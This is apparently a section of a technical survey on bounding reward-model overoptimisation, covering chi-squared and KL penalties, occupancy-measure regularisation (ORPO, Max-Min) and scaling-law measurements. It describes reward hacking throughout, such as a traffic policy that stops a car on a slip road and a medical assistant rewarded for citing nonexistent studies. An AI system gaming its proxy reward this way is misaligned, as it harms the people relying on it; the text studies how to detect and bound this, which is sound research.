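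### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice, because it can reject better responses that are only slightly unusual. The paper's own method, caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Poor predictions suggest that a response is unfamiliar, so the method lowers that response's score before choosing the highest-scoring response. On GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with caution kept improving.

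Caution adjusts the score of each response separately, whereas the chi-squared penalty uses one β for all of them. This helps if the proxy's mistakes occur mainly on unfamiliar responses. It would not help when the proxy overrates a response whose features the second network predicts well, which could be a fluent medical answer citing a study that does not exist.

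## Applying the bound to agents that act over many steps

The bounds so far treat a whole response as a single action. An agent that drives a car or sets insulin doses acts many times, and each action affects the states it faces later, so two policies can act almost identically at every step and still end up in very different states.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Suppose a controller runs a machine at normal or high speed at each step. A single step at high speed permanently knocks the machine out of alignment, and every part it makes afterwards is defective. The proxy reward ignores defects, so it is correct until the machine goes out of alignment and 1 point too high at every step afterwards. Later steps count for less because the discount factor γ is 0.99. Step t has weight 0.01 × 0.99^t, and the weights add up to one.

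| | Reference policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high speed at each step while aligned | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of time aligned | 91.0% | 50.3% |
| Share of time out of alignment | 9.0% | 49.7% |
| Average error of the proxy | 0.09 | 0.50 |

While the machine is aligned, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.08. Once it is no longer aligned, the speed doesn't matter, so we assume both policies act alike. The divergence averaged over the optimised policy's time is then 0.04. The standard deviation of the error under the reference policy is 0.286, so using 0.04 in the centred bound would limit the rise in the average error to √0.04 × 0.286, or about 0.06. The actual rise is 0.41, about seven times as large.

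The bound has to compare how the policies spend their time. The share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state s and action a is its occupancy measure,

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t. A policy's average discounted reward is the average of the reward over this distribution. The density ratio becomes w = μ_π/μ_ref, and the basic and centred bounds hold without further change. In the example the error depends only on the state, so it is enough to compare the shares of time in each state. Their chi-squared divergence is 2.02, and √2.02 × 0.286 = 0.41, which is exactly the rise in the error.

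*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more realistic case from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy trained to save money on insulin tends to give slightly less of it than the reference policy. The two policies' doses look similar, but under the trained policy the patients' typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities is safe in every environment. For any divergence in the family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any penalty that is an increasing function of it, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised proxy reward but earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the proof, the reference policy permanently leaves a good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the other policy leaves with twice that probability. As γ approaches 1, the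 divergence between their actions shrinks to zero, but the other policy still spends about a third less time in the good state.

In the proof, the environment is chosen after the penalty, so a designer who knows the time horizon can do better, at least with KL. The KL divergence between two policies' whole histories is the sum of the divergences between their actions at each step, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Looking only at the current state and action discards information, which can only lower the divergence. The occupancy KL is therefore at most the average action KL multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). For the machine, the average action KL is 0.007 nats, which gives a limit of 0.71, and the KL between the shares of time is 0.55. A penalty on average action KL needs a weight that grows with the horizon. For C, the coefficients of successive steps multiply rather than add.

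The distinction disappears when a language model gives one response to one prompt, since the policy cannot affect which prompt it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Defining a proxy by its correlation with the true reward

The reward error ε is meaningful only if the proxy and the true reward are on the same scale, and many hand-written proxies use a different scale. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which the true reward is based on commute time and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. They therefore describe a proxy by r, its correlation with the true reward over the occupancy measure of the reference policy (which they call the base policy), and require only that r be positive. The two rewards may still differ by any amount in states that the reference policy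 rarely visits.

Under their definition, a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the optimised policy stops a car on the slip road to a motorway. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the correlation between speed and short commutes in ordinary traffic.

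This threshold makes hacking a narrower category than overoptimisation. If optimisation first raises the true reward by 2 points and then lowers it by 1, the policy has overoptimised, but it has not hacked the proxy in this sense because it still beats the reference policy.

A learned reward model with a small error also meets the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if ε² is at most a fraction δ of the variance of the true reward, the correlation r is at least 1 − δ. A slightly more careful version of their argument raises this lower bound to √(1 − δ), so an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least about 0.95.

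### Theorem 5.1

In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy and J(π, R) the average discounted reward of policy π. The standard deviations σ_R and σ_R̃ are those under the reference policy, π_base. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any policy that visits only combinations of state and action that the reference policy also visits:

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_π_base)) ].

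The left-hand side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The right-hand side is the gain in proxy reward minus an allowance for error.

To prove it, let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards after shifting and scaling each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The theorem is then a rearrangement of

E_π[Z̃ − r·Z] ≤ √((1 − r²) · chi-squared).

Under the reference policy, Z̃ − r·Z has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². The centred bound therefore limits its mean under π to √(chi-squared) · √(1 − r²), which completes the proof.

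Multiplying out the constants gives an objective for training:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ·√(chi-squared), with λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²).

The divergence is zero for the reference policy. If a policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on this objective, the right-hand side of the theorem is at least zero, so the policy cannot have hacked the proxy. The guarantee requires λ to be large enough for the actual correlation. λ is 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy when r is 0.8, and 0.95 when r is 0.3.

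Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r in the bound. The proxy reward can rise by at most √(chi-squared) standard deviations, so the theorem can guarantee at most √(chi-squared) · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With a divergence of 4, this limit is 1.0 standard deviation when r is 0.8 but only 0.31 when r is 0.3.

### A tighter limit by elementary geometry

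The following elementary calculation gives the best possible lower limit for a known correlation, divergence and proxy gain. Let a be the proxy gain in standard deviations, and write the standardised true reward as

Z = r·Z̃ + √(1 − r²)·U,

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then r·a + √(1 − r²)·E_π[U].

The density ratio splits in the same way. The part of w − 1 that follows the proxy is a·Z̃, because the average of (w − 1)·Z̃ under the reference policy is a. The mean square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, so the remaining part has a mean square of chi-squared − a². Only this remaining part can change the average of U, and by Cauchy–Schwarz it can lower that average by at most √(chi-squared − a²). Therefore

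true gain ≥ r·a − √(1 − r²)·√(chi-squared − a²).

This is the worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues given earlier, so some true reward with correlation r attains it. If r = 0.8, chi-squared = 4 and a = 1.8, the tight limit is 1.44 − 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.92 standard deviations, while Theorem 5.1 gives (1.8 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.75.

The two limits always have the same sign, and both are positive exactly when a/√(chi-squared) is greater than √(1 − r²). Theorem 5.1 is therefore as good as the tight version for deciding whether a policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, but it understates the guaranteed improvement.

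The ratio a/√(chi-squared) is the correlation between w and the proxy. It must exceed 0.6 when r is 0.8, and 0.95 when r is 0.3. In the single-step problem, a chi-squared penalty that removes no responses makes this correlation 1. An agent in an environment has less freedom because it can change its occupancy measure only through its actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which this prevents any guarantee, even though one policy would improve both rewards. In their example with r = 0.5, three-quarters of the proxy's variance comes from the difference between two starting states, and the policy cannot choose where it starts. The correlation between w and the proxy never exceeds 0.5, well below the required 0.87. The objective is still safe to maximise, but doing so may leave the policy unchanged.

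### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A language model gives the probability of any response, but nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a policy in a traffic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the density ratio w with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. If half the samples come from each policy, the probability that a given sample came from the optimised policy is w/(1 + w), so the log-odds are log w, which is what an ideal discriminator outputs. Averaging w − 1 over the optimised policy's samples gives the chi-squared divergence.

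Their algorithm is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). It repeats three steps:

1. Run both policies and train the discriminator on the results.
2. Lower the proxy reward of each sampled state and action by λ·w/√(chi-squared), using the estimated values.
3. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adjustment in the second step is the derivative of the penalty λ·√(chi-squared) with respect to the time spent on that state and action. It is largest where the policy spends far more time than the reference policy does.

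Very large ratios make this unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the adjustment, and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. Training failed without clipping, but changing the clipping limit tenfold made little difference. As shown earlier, rare large ratios can account for much of C, so the trimmed estimate is unsafe as evidence for a guarantee. However, the discriminator matched the exact log ratio well in a test on the diabetes simulator.

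Liu and colleagues found that ORPO trains its discriminator too little. In their traffic runs, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs for which the discriminator's ratio was infinite, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply to it. Training the discriminator for longer halved this share. They also prove that the average error in w under the reference policy shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples. A small average error does not ensure a good estimate of chi-squared, because chi-squared depends on the square of w.

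### Results in four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy measures, using both KL and chi-squared divergence for each. Besides the traffic and diabetes tasks, they used a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the language-model task, a model with 1.4 billion parameters optimised the score from a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

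The table gives the median true reward over five runs with each method's best penalty weight. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
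| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| State-occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| State-occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| State–action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| State–action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed from optimising the proxy alone. The choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy mattered most for diabetes, where action penalties did not improve on the reference policy and the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, action penalties achieved most of the possible gain. A chi-squared penalty on the state distribution alone did badly there. The theorem covers this penalty only when rewards do not depend on the action.

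The choice between KL and chi-squared made less difference. Chi-squared did slightly better with state–action occupancy in all three simulators, but KL gave the best overall result in the pandemic simulator. Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in a fifth environment, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. It reached 9.2 there with state–action occupancy, compared with 7.3 for the best KL weight.

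Chi-squared was also easier to tune in the language-model task, where it beat the reference policy over a hundredfold range of weights, compared with about a threefold range for KL. With the best weight for each, GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared models' responses to the reference policy's in 52.8% of comparisons, and the KL models' responses to the reference policy's in 51.5%. One of the five KL runs won only 12% of its comparisons.

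How the penalties were added to the language-model training may explain part of this difference. For KL, Laidlaw and colleagues added λ·(log w + 1/w − 1) to the loss. The average of this term is the KL divergence. But the gradient of log w averages to zero over samples from the current policy, so differentiating the term on those samples gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), in which the two policies are swapped. This swapped divergence hardly penalises a large rise in the probability of a rare response. The gradient of their chi-squared term contains the same swapped part, plus half the gradient of the chi-squared divergence. An ordinary KL penalty might therefore have done better.

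The best weights also came from comparing true rewards, which a designer would not have. In traffic, diabetes and the tomato grid, the best weight for chi-squared on state–action occupancy was 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy. Theorem 5.1 supports a weight this small only if r is at least 0.98. The experiments therefore show that the penalty works well in practice, but not that the theorem guaranteed these results.

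### The need for a capable reference policy

A critic can object that holding a policy close to the reference policy is useful only if the reference policy is already capable. If the reference policy spends a fraction p of its time in some desirable set of states, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a policy with coefficient C spends at most √(C·p) of its time there. With a chi-squared divergence of 4, a state that takes up one millionth of the reference policy's time can take up at most about 0.2% of the new policy's time. Spending half its time there would require a C of at least 250,000. The true reward can rise by at most √(chi-squared) standard deviations, or 2 in this case.

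The objection is correct. The method can refine a competent policy, but it cannot safely discover a strategy that the reference policy almost never tries. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the learned policy is near-optimal if the reference policy is, but that result assumes the reference policy already has the capability in question.

The reference policies in their simulators all imitated reasonable behaviour: a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and a mixture of hand-written and real government responses to the pandemic. Even so, the best pandemic policy closed only 21% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, possibly because much better strategies were too far from anything in that mixture.

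### Training against the worst true reward

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed Max-Min, which trains the policy to maximise the tight limit derived above. In effect, the policy is trained against an adversary that picks the worst true reward with correlation r. Because the limit subtracts a² from the divergence, Max-Min does not penalise movement that only follows the proxy, whereas ORPO penalises all movement.

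The next table compares the methods. The worst-case reward is in standard deviations above the reference policy, and the true reward is in the environment's own units (thousands for diabetes). The reference policies differ slightly from those in the earlier experiments.

| Environment | r | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
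| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-Min greatly improves the worst case, partly because its discriminator is better trained. Giving ORPO the same discriminator training raised its worst case for diabetes from −27.5 to −8.8. Max-Min achieved a higher true reward than ORPO in the pandemic and diabetes simulators, but a lower one in traffic, the language-model task and the tomato grid.

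None of the worst-case figures in the table is positive, so none of these policies has a guarantee against reward hacking at the stated correlation. The reference policy would score zero on the Max-Min objective, so training did not find the maximum. Some of the figures also conflict. For the language model, Max-Min's reported proxy gain of 0.84 and worst case of −0.10 imply a chi-squared divergence of about 0.9, which would limit the gain in true reward to about 1 standard deviation, but the reported gain is 5.4. Either the discriminator underestimated the divergence or the standard deviation used for scaling was too small. The diabetes results have the same problem.

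The designer also has to choose r without observing the true reward. Liu and colleagues did this by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst case. The choice of r strongly affects the results. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference policy's true reward at two of the eight values tested between 0.1 and 0.8 (0.3 and 0.4) and fell below it at the other six. ORPO, with the corresponding weights, beat it at six of the eight. In the tomato grid, Max-Min succeeded at five of the eight and ORPO at none, with true rewards below 1. Laidlaw and colleagues had obtained rewards of 8.0 and 8.6 from ORPO in that grid with similar weights, so these comparisons seem to depend heavily on implementation details.

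A second version of Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which rules out many implausible rewards and lets the designer see which feature leaves the policy most exposed. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. This version also had the highest true reward of any method in the pandemic, −9.9. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the worst case fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designer's list includes every feature that matters.

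## Judging how loose the bound is

In the earlier example with three responses, the basic bound exceeded policy P's average error by only 4%. For other proxies and policies, it is hundreds of times too large. It can also be too small if the designer uses a wrong value of ε or C. The checks below help to tell these cases apart.

### How closely the policy follows the errors

The rise in the average error equals the centred bound, √(chi-squared) · sd_ref(e), times the correlation between w and e, which can be tiny.

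Suppose the proxy's scores and errors are jointly normal under the reference policy, the errors have standard deviation σ, and the designer trains with a KL penalty until the KL divergence reaches 8 nats. The average score then rises by four standard deviations, and the average error rises by 4σ times the correlation between score and error. The average error therefore rises by at most 4σ, which happens if the true reward is constant. C is exp(16), or about 8.9 million, so the chi-squared bound is about 2,980σ, or 745 times the largest possible rise. The KL bound for normal errors is exactly 4σ.

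The chi-squared bound is so large because it allows for an error proportional to w − 1. That error is close to zero on almost every reference response, but about nine million σ on a response that scores eight standard deviations above average. The reference policy produces a score that high less than once in 10¹⁵ draws. A designer who knows both rewards lie on a ten-point scale can often rule out an error of that size.

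The basic bound is useless once √C · ε exceeds the known reward range R, or equivalently when C exceeds (R/ε)². If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.05, this threshold is C = 400, which best-of-N reaches at N of about 800.

The bound is much closer to the actual rise for best-of-N with moderate N. The next table is for a proxy whose scores are normal and consist entirely of error, so the actual rise is the expected maximum of N normal draws.

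| N | Actual rise in average error | Centred bound | Bound divided by actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.69σ | 1.5 |
| 256 | 2.83σ | 11.3σ | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 3.25σ | 22.6σ | 7.0 |
| 8,192 | 3.80σ | 64.0σ | 17 |

If the errors make up only a quarter of the proxy's variance and are independent of the true reward, the actual rises halve and the values in the last column double.

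### Measured curves up to 2024

Experiments show how far the convenient assumption of normal errors holds, but human labels would make them expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

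They set the true reward of the initial policy to zero and wrote d for √KL. Two formulas fitted the true reward of the optimised policy:

- best-of-N: d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10 nats).

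The proxy's own scores were harder to fit, but eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. If so, the proxy–true gap for best-of-N is the sum of a term in d and a term in d². Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, d grows by a factor of 1.3 and d² by a factor of 1.7, so the gap grows by a factor of at most 1.7, while √C grows by a factor of 7.7. The KL bound for sub-gamma errors, σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, also has a term in d and a term in d², so it matches the shape of the measured gap much better than √C does.

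The mismatch is larger for reinforcement learning. Between 4 and 9 nats, the fitted gap grows by a factor of at most 2.4, while √C grows by a factor of 12 even with C at exp(KL), its smallest possible value for a given KL.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the whole curve, because with them the true reward would gain a fixed share of every increase in the proxy reward and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A designer who sees the true reward fall should therefore not rely on the 4σ calculation.

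A curve measured for one method poorly predicts the curve for another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in true reward. They point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning also gave a larger gap between proxy and true reward at the same KL, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

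*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests the reinforcement-learning formula on DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the true reward. That formula had about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

### Measurements from 2026

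Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the true reward, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

The fits relate the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N to the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit used only ten trained proxies, so the exact form is uncertain, but the highest reward clearly grows slowly with M.

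They also derive a ceiling on the true gain from a simple model. Each response's true reward is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the true gain of any policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term in the minimum is 6.4 nats and the ceiling is 3.6σ. Optimising beyond 6.4 nats cannot raise this ceiling, so any proxy gain above 3.6σ must be error. The ceiling may not apply to a real system, because real rewards are not independent across responses. A reward model can learn that accurate answers are better in general.

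These experiments provide limited evidence about C. Aouad and colleagues plot each proxy in units of its own standard deviation, so the distance between a proxy curve and a true-reward curve does not measure the gap between proxy and true reward. They also imitate training with a KL penalty by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. This sample leaves out most of the rare responses that could make C large. No density ratio on it can exceed 8,192, so neither can C, whereas the idealised policy at 8 nats had a C of 8.9 million.

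*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots a similar substitute for the true reward against KL, for several sizes of policy and reward model, but warns that the plots are not a fitted law. Some of the recorded KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and how the values arose could not be fully reconstructed.

The measured curves therefore support the slower growth of the KL bounds for common errors, up to about 10 nats. They provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million responses, because no experiment here drew more than 60,000 responses per prompt.

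### Using the structure of the reward model

The basic bound allows any pattern of errors, but a particular kind of reward model can produce only some patterns. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward both belong to a known class of reward functions. Define

C_class = the largest value of E_π[(r − r*)²] / E_ref[(r − r*)²] for any r in the class.

An average absolute error is at most the root-mean-square error, so

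E_π|e| ≤ √E_π[e²] ≤ √C_class · ε.

C_class never exceeds C_max, because E_π[e²] = E_ref[w·e²], but it can exceed C. If the class allows a reward function to be wrong about only one response, the ratio for that error is that response's w, which can be larger than C. Averaging the error before squaring it gives a smaller or equal coefficient. The largest value of (E_π[r − r*])² / E_ref[(r − r*)²] never exceeds C or C_class, and its square root, multiplied by ε, bounds the proxy–true gap.

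*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a coefficient of this second kind for preference data. In Rashidinejad and Tian's version of the formula, the error on one response is replaced by the difference between the errors on two responses to the same prompt, one from the policy and one from a baseline policy. *Hybrid RL* (2022) proves that a related coefficient for multi-step tasks is smaller than the usual one based on density ratios.

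For a general class, the designer cannot calculate these coefficients without knowing r*. The difficulty disappears if every reward in the class is a weighted sum of known features φ(y). The error is then v·φ(y), where v is the difference between the proxy's weights and the true ones. Let Σ_π and Σ_ref be the averages of the matrix φφᵀ under the two policies. The ratio of squared errors becomes

vᵀΣ_π v / vᵀΣ_ref v,

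and its largest value over all v is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ref⁻¹Σ_π. The unknown weights have dropped out. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) uses a quantity of this kind, called the relative condition number, and notes that it never exceeds the maximum density ratio.

A centred version is usually smaller. Let m_π and m_ref be the average feature vectors and S the covariance matrix of the features under the reference policy. The average error rises by v·(m_π − m_ref), and its variance on reference responses is vᵀSv. Substituting u = S^(1/2)v and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

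rise in average error ≤ D · sd_ref(e), where D² = (m_π − m_ref)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m_π − m_ref).

D is the Mahalanobis distance. D² replaces the chi-squared divergence and never exceeds it. The designer can estimate D² from the features of sampled responses, without density ratios.

D can be small even when C is very large. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among a million responses, and the reward depends only on length. The optimised policy always gives the same response, which is one standard deviation longer than average. C is one million, so the chi-squared bound is 1,000 times sd_ref(e). D is 1, so the structured bound is sd_ref(e). In the normal case at 8 nats, if the rewards are weighted sums of normal features, D is 4 and the structured bound gives the 4σ limit.

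Published coefficients of this type are not interchangeable. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) lists four, one of which averages φᵀΣ_ref⁻¹φ over the policy's responses. When the policy is identical to the reference policy, this average equals the number of features, for example 4,096, while D is zero.

All these gains depend on the feature list. Suppose the medical assistant's features describe length and tone but not whether the cited studies exist. If optimisation leaves length and tone unchanged, D is zero and the structured bound allows no rise in the average error, even though the proxy overrates the answers by 2.5 points.

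*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses structure differently. It bounds the error in the reward model's parameters, which gives a value for ε instead of C. For non-linear models, the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the designer collects more comparisons. The new bound shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows, and one version depends on the learned parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so the designer can calculate it.

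For a linear reward model, the formula has explicit constants. With 84 parameters (the number in the paper's experiment) and 100,000 comparisons, it limits the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences to 0.18 at 95% confidence, if no candidate model predicts a difference above 1. If predicted differences can reach 5, the limit is 5.4, which is useless because it exceeds the largest difference any candidate can predict.

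The bound also requires the comparisons to provide information about every combination of parameters. Chen and colleagues measure this by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix to which each comparison adds one direction, and their bound gives no guarantee if that eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalue is always zero when parameters outnumber comparisons. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a reward model with a billion trainable parameters and 100,000 comparisons.

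### Estimating C from samples

After reinforcement learning, no formula gives C exactly, so the designer has to estimate it by averaging w over sampled responses. But a few very large ratios may account for most of that average.

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. The result requires the logarithm of the density ratio to stay fairly close to its average.

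We can apply the theorem to C by taking the target to be the optimised policy reweighted by w, which weights each response by its contribution to C. In the normal case with a KL penalty, the target's KL divergence from the optimised policy equals the optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so estimating C from the optimised policy's responses takes about exp(KL) samples. The target's divergence from the reference policy is four times as large, so estimating C from reference responses takes about exp(4·KL) samples.

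| KL (nats) | C | Samples from the optimised policy, exp(KL) | Its responses that supply half of C | Samples from the reference policy, exp(4·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 7 | 1 in 44 | 3,000 |
| 4.55 | 8,900 | 95 | 1 in 780 | 80 million |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 3,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 8 × 10¹³ |

The sample sizes are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At 8 nats, a sample of 3,000 has a 91% chance of missing every response in the group that supplies half of C. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the logarithm of the sample size only to within the typical spread of log w, which is 4 here. A careful designer would draw several hundred thousand responses.

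The estimated standard error can be small even when the estimate is far off. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are. In their example, one distribution describes 100 tosses of a fair coin and the other 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. This resembles a policy that favours one of two tokens at each of 100 positions. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats and C is 2.8 million. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even while the actual error was large.

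One suggested test accepts a sample only if the largest ratio's share of the sum of all the ratios is, on average, below a threshold such as 1%. This test can fail. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy and one half under the optimised policy. A sample of a million responses from the reference policy will almost certainly not include it. Every ratio in the sample is then about one half, so the test accepts the sample, although C is 250 million. Responses from the optimised policy reveal the problem immediately, which is another reason to sample from that policy.

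*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size equal to the number of draws divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. If one of 1,000 draws carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, this formula gives 63, while the more common (Σw)²/Σw² gives 4. The second formula is the right one for a bound based on C, because both depend on squared ratios.

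The regret guarantee uses the comparator's coefficient C*, which may be even harder to estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the best policy's coefficient exactly from data, because the best policy is unknown, and suggests substitutes such as effective sample sizes. The designer can avoid the problem by choosing a comparator with a known coefficient, such as a policy that picks at random from the best sixteenth of reference responses.

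### Inputs that make the bound false

The bound holds whenever the values of ε and C are correct, even if it is loose. If the value of ε is too small, the calculated bound can fall below the actual error. The shortfall in the bound grows with optimisation, because optimisation increases C and the formula multiplies any underestimate of ε by √C.

One cause is a change of prompts. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on general questions and 1 on coding questions. The evaluator's test set contains 1% coding questions, so ε is 0.11, but users ask coding questions half the time. With no optimisation, C for the responses is 1 and the bound is 0.11, yet the average error can be 0.53. The density ratio has to include the change in prompts, which gives a C of 25 and a valid bound of 0.56.

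The number of prompts matters as well as the number of responses. Lee and colleagues' error bounds contain a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. If half the variation in the squared error lies between prompts, 100 responses to each of 100 prompts give only about as precise an estimate of ε² as one response to each of 200 prompts.

A second cause is measuring ε on another model's responses while computing C against the initial model. In Rashidinejad and Tian's construction, this gives a C of 1.24 instead of about 220.

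Rare, large errors are harder to detect. A sample of 1,000 reference answers from the medical assistant will probably contain no invented study, so the evaluator would measure an ε of zero and calculate a bound of zero, although the actual average error is 2.5 points. The rare-event theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines, similarly implies that the evaluator needs at least about 10,000 reference answers to estimate how often the optimised assistant invents studies. This is because only one in 10,000 reference answers contains an invented study.

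An evaluator can allow for errors that did not appear. If n reference responses contain no errors, then with 95% confidence at most a fraction 3/n of all reference responses contain one. If no error can exceed B, then ε is at most B·√(3/n). To guarantee an average error below g after optimisation, the evaluator needs

n ≥ 3 · C · B² / g².

With B = 5 points and g = 1 point, best-of-16 requires about 620 labelled responses with no errors among them. The optimised medical assistant, where C is 2,500, requires 187,500.

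The labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out mismatches between the labels and what people want, as when a robotic hand learns only to appear to grasp a ball. If the doctors who rate the medical answers do not check the citations, their ratings will contain the same error as the proxy's scores, and the measured ε will be zero however many answers they rate.

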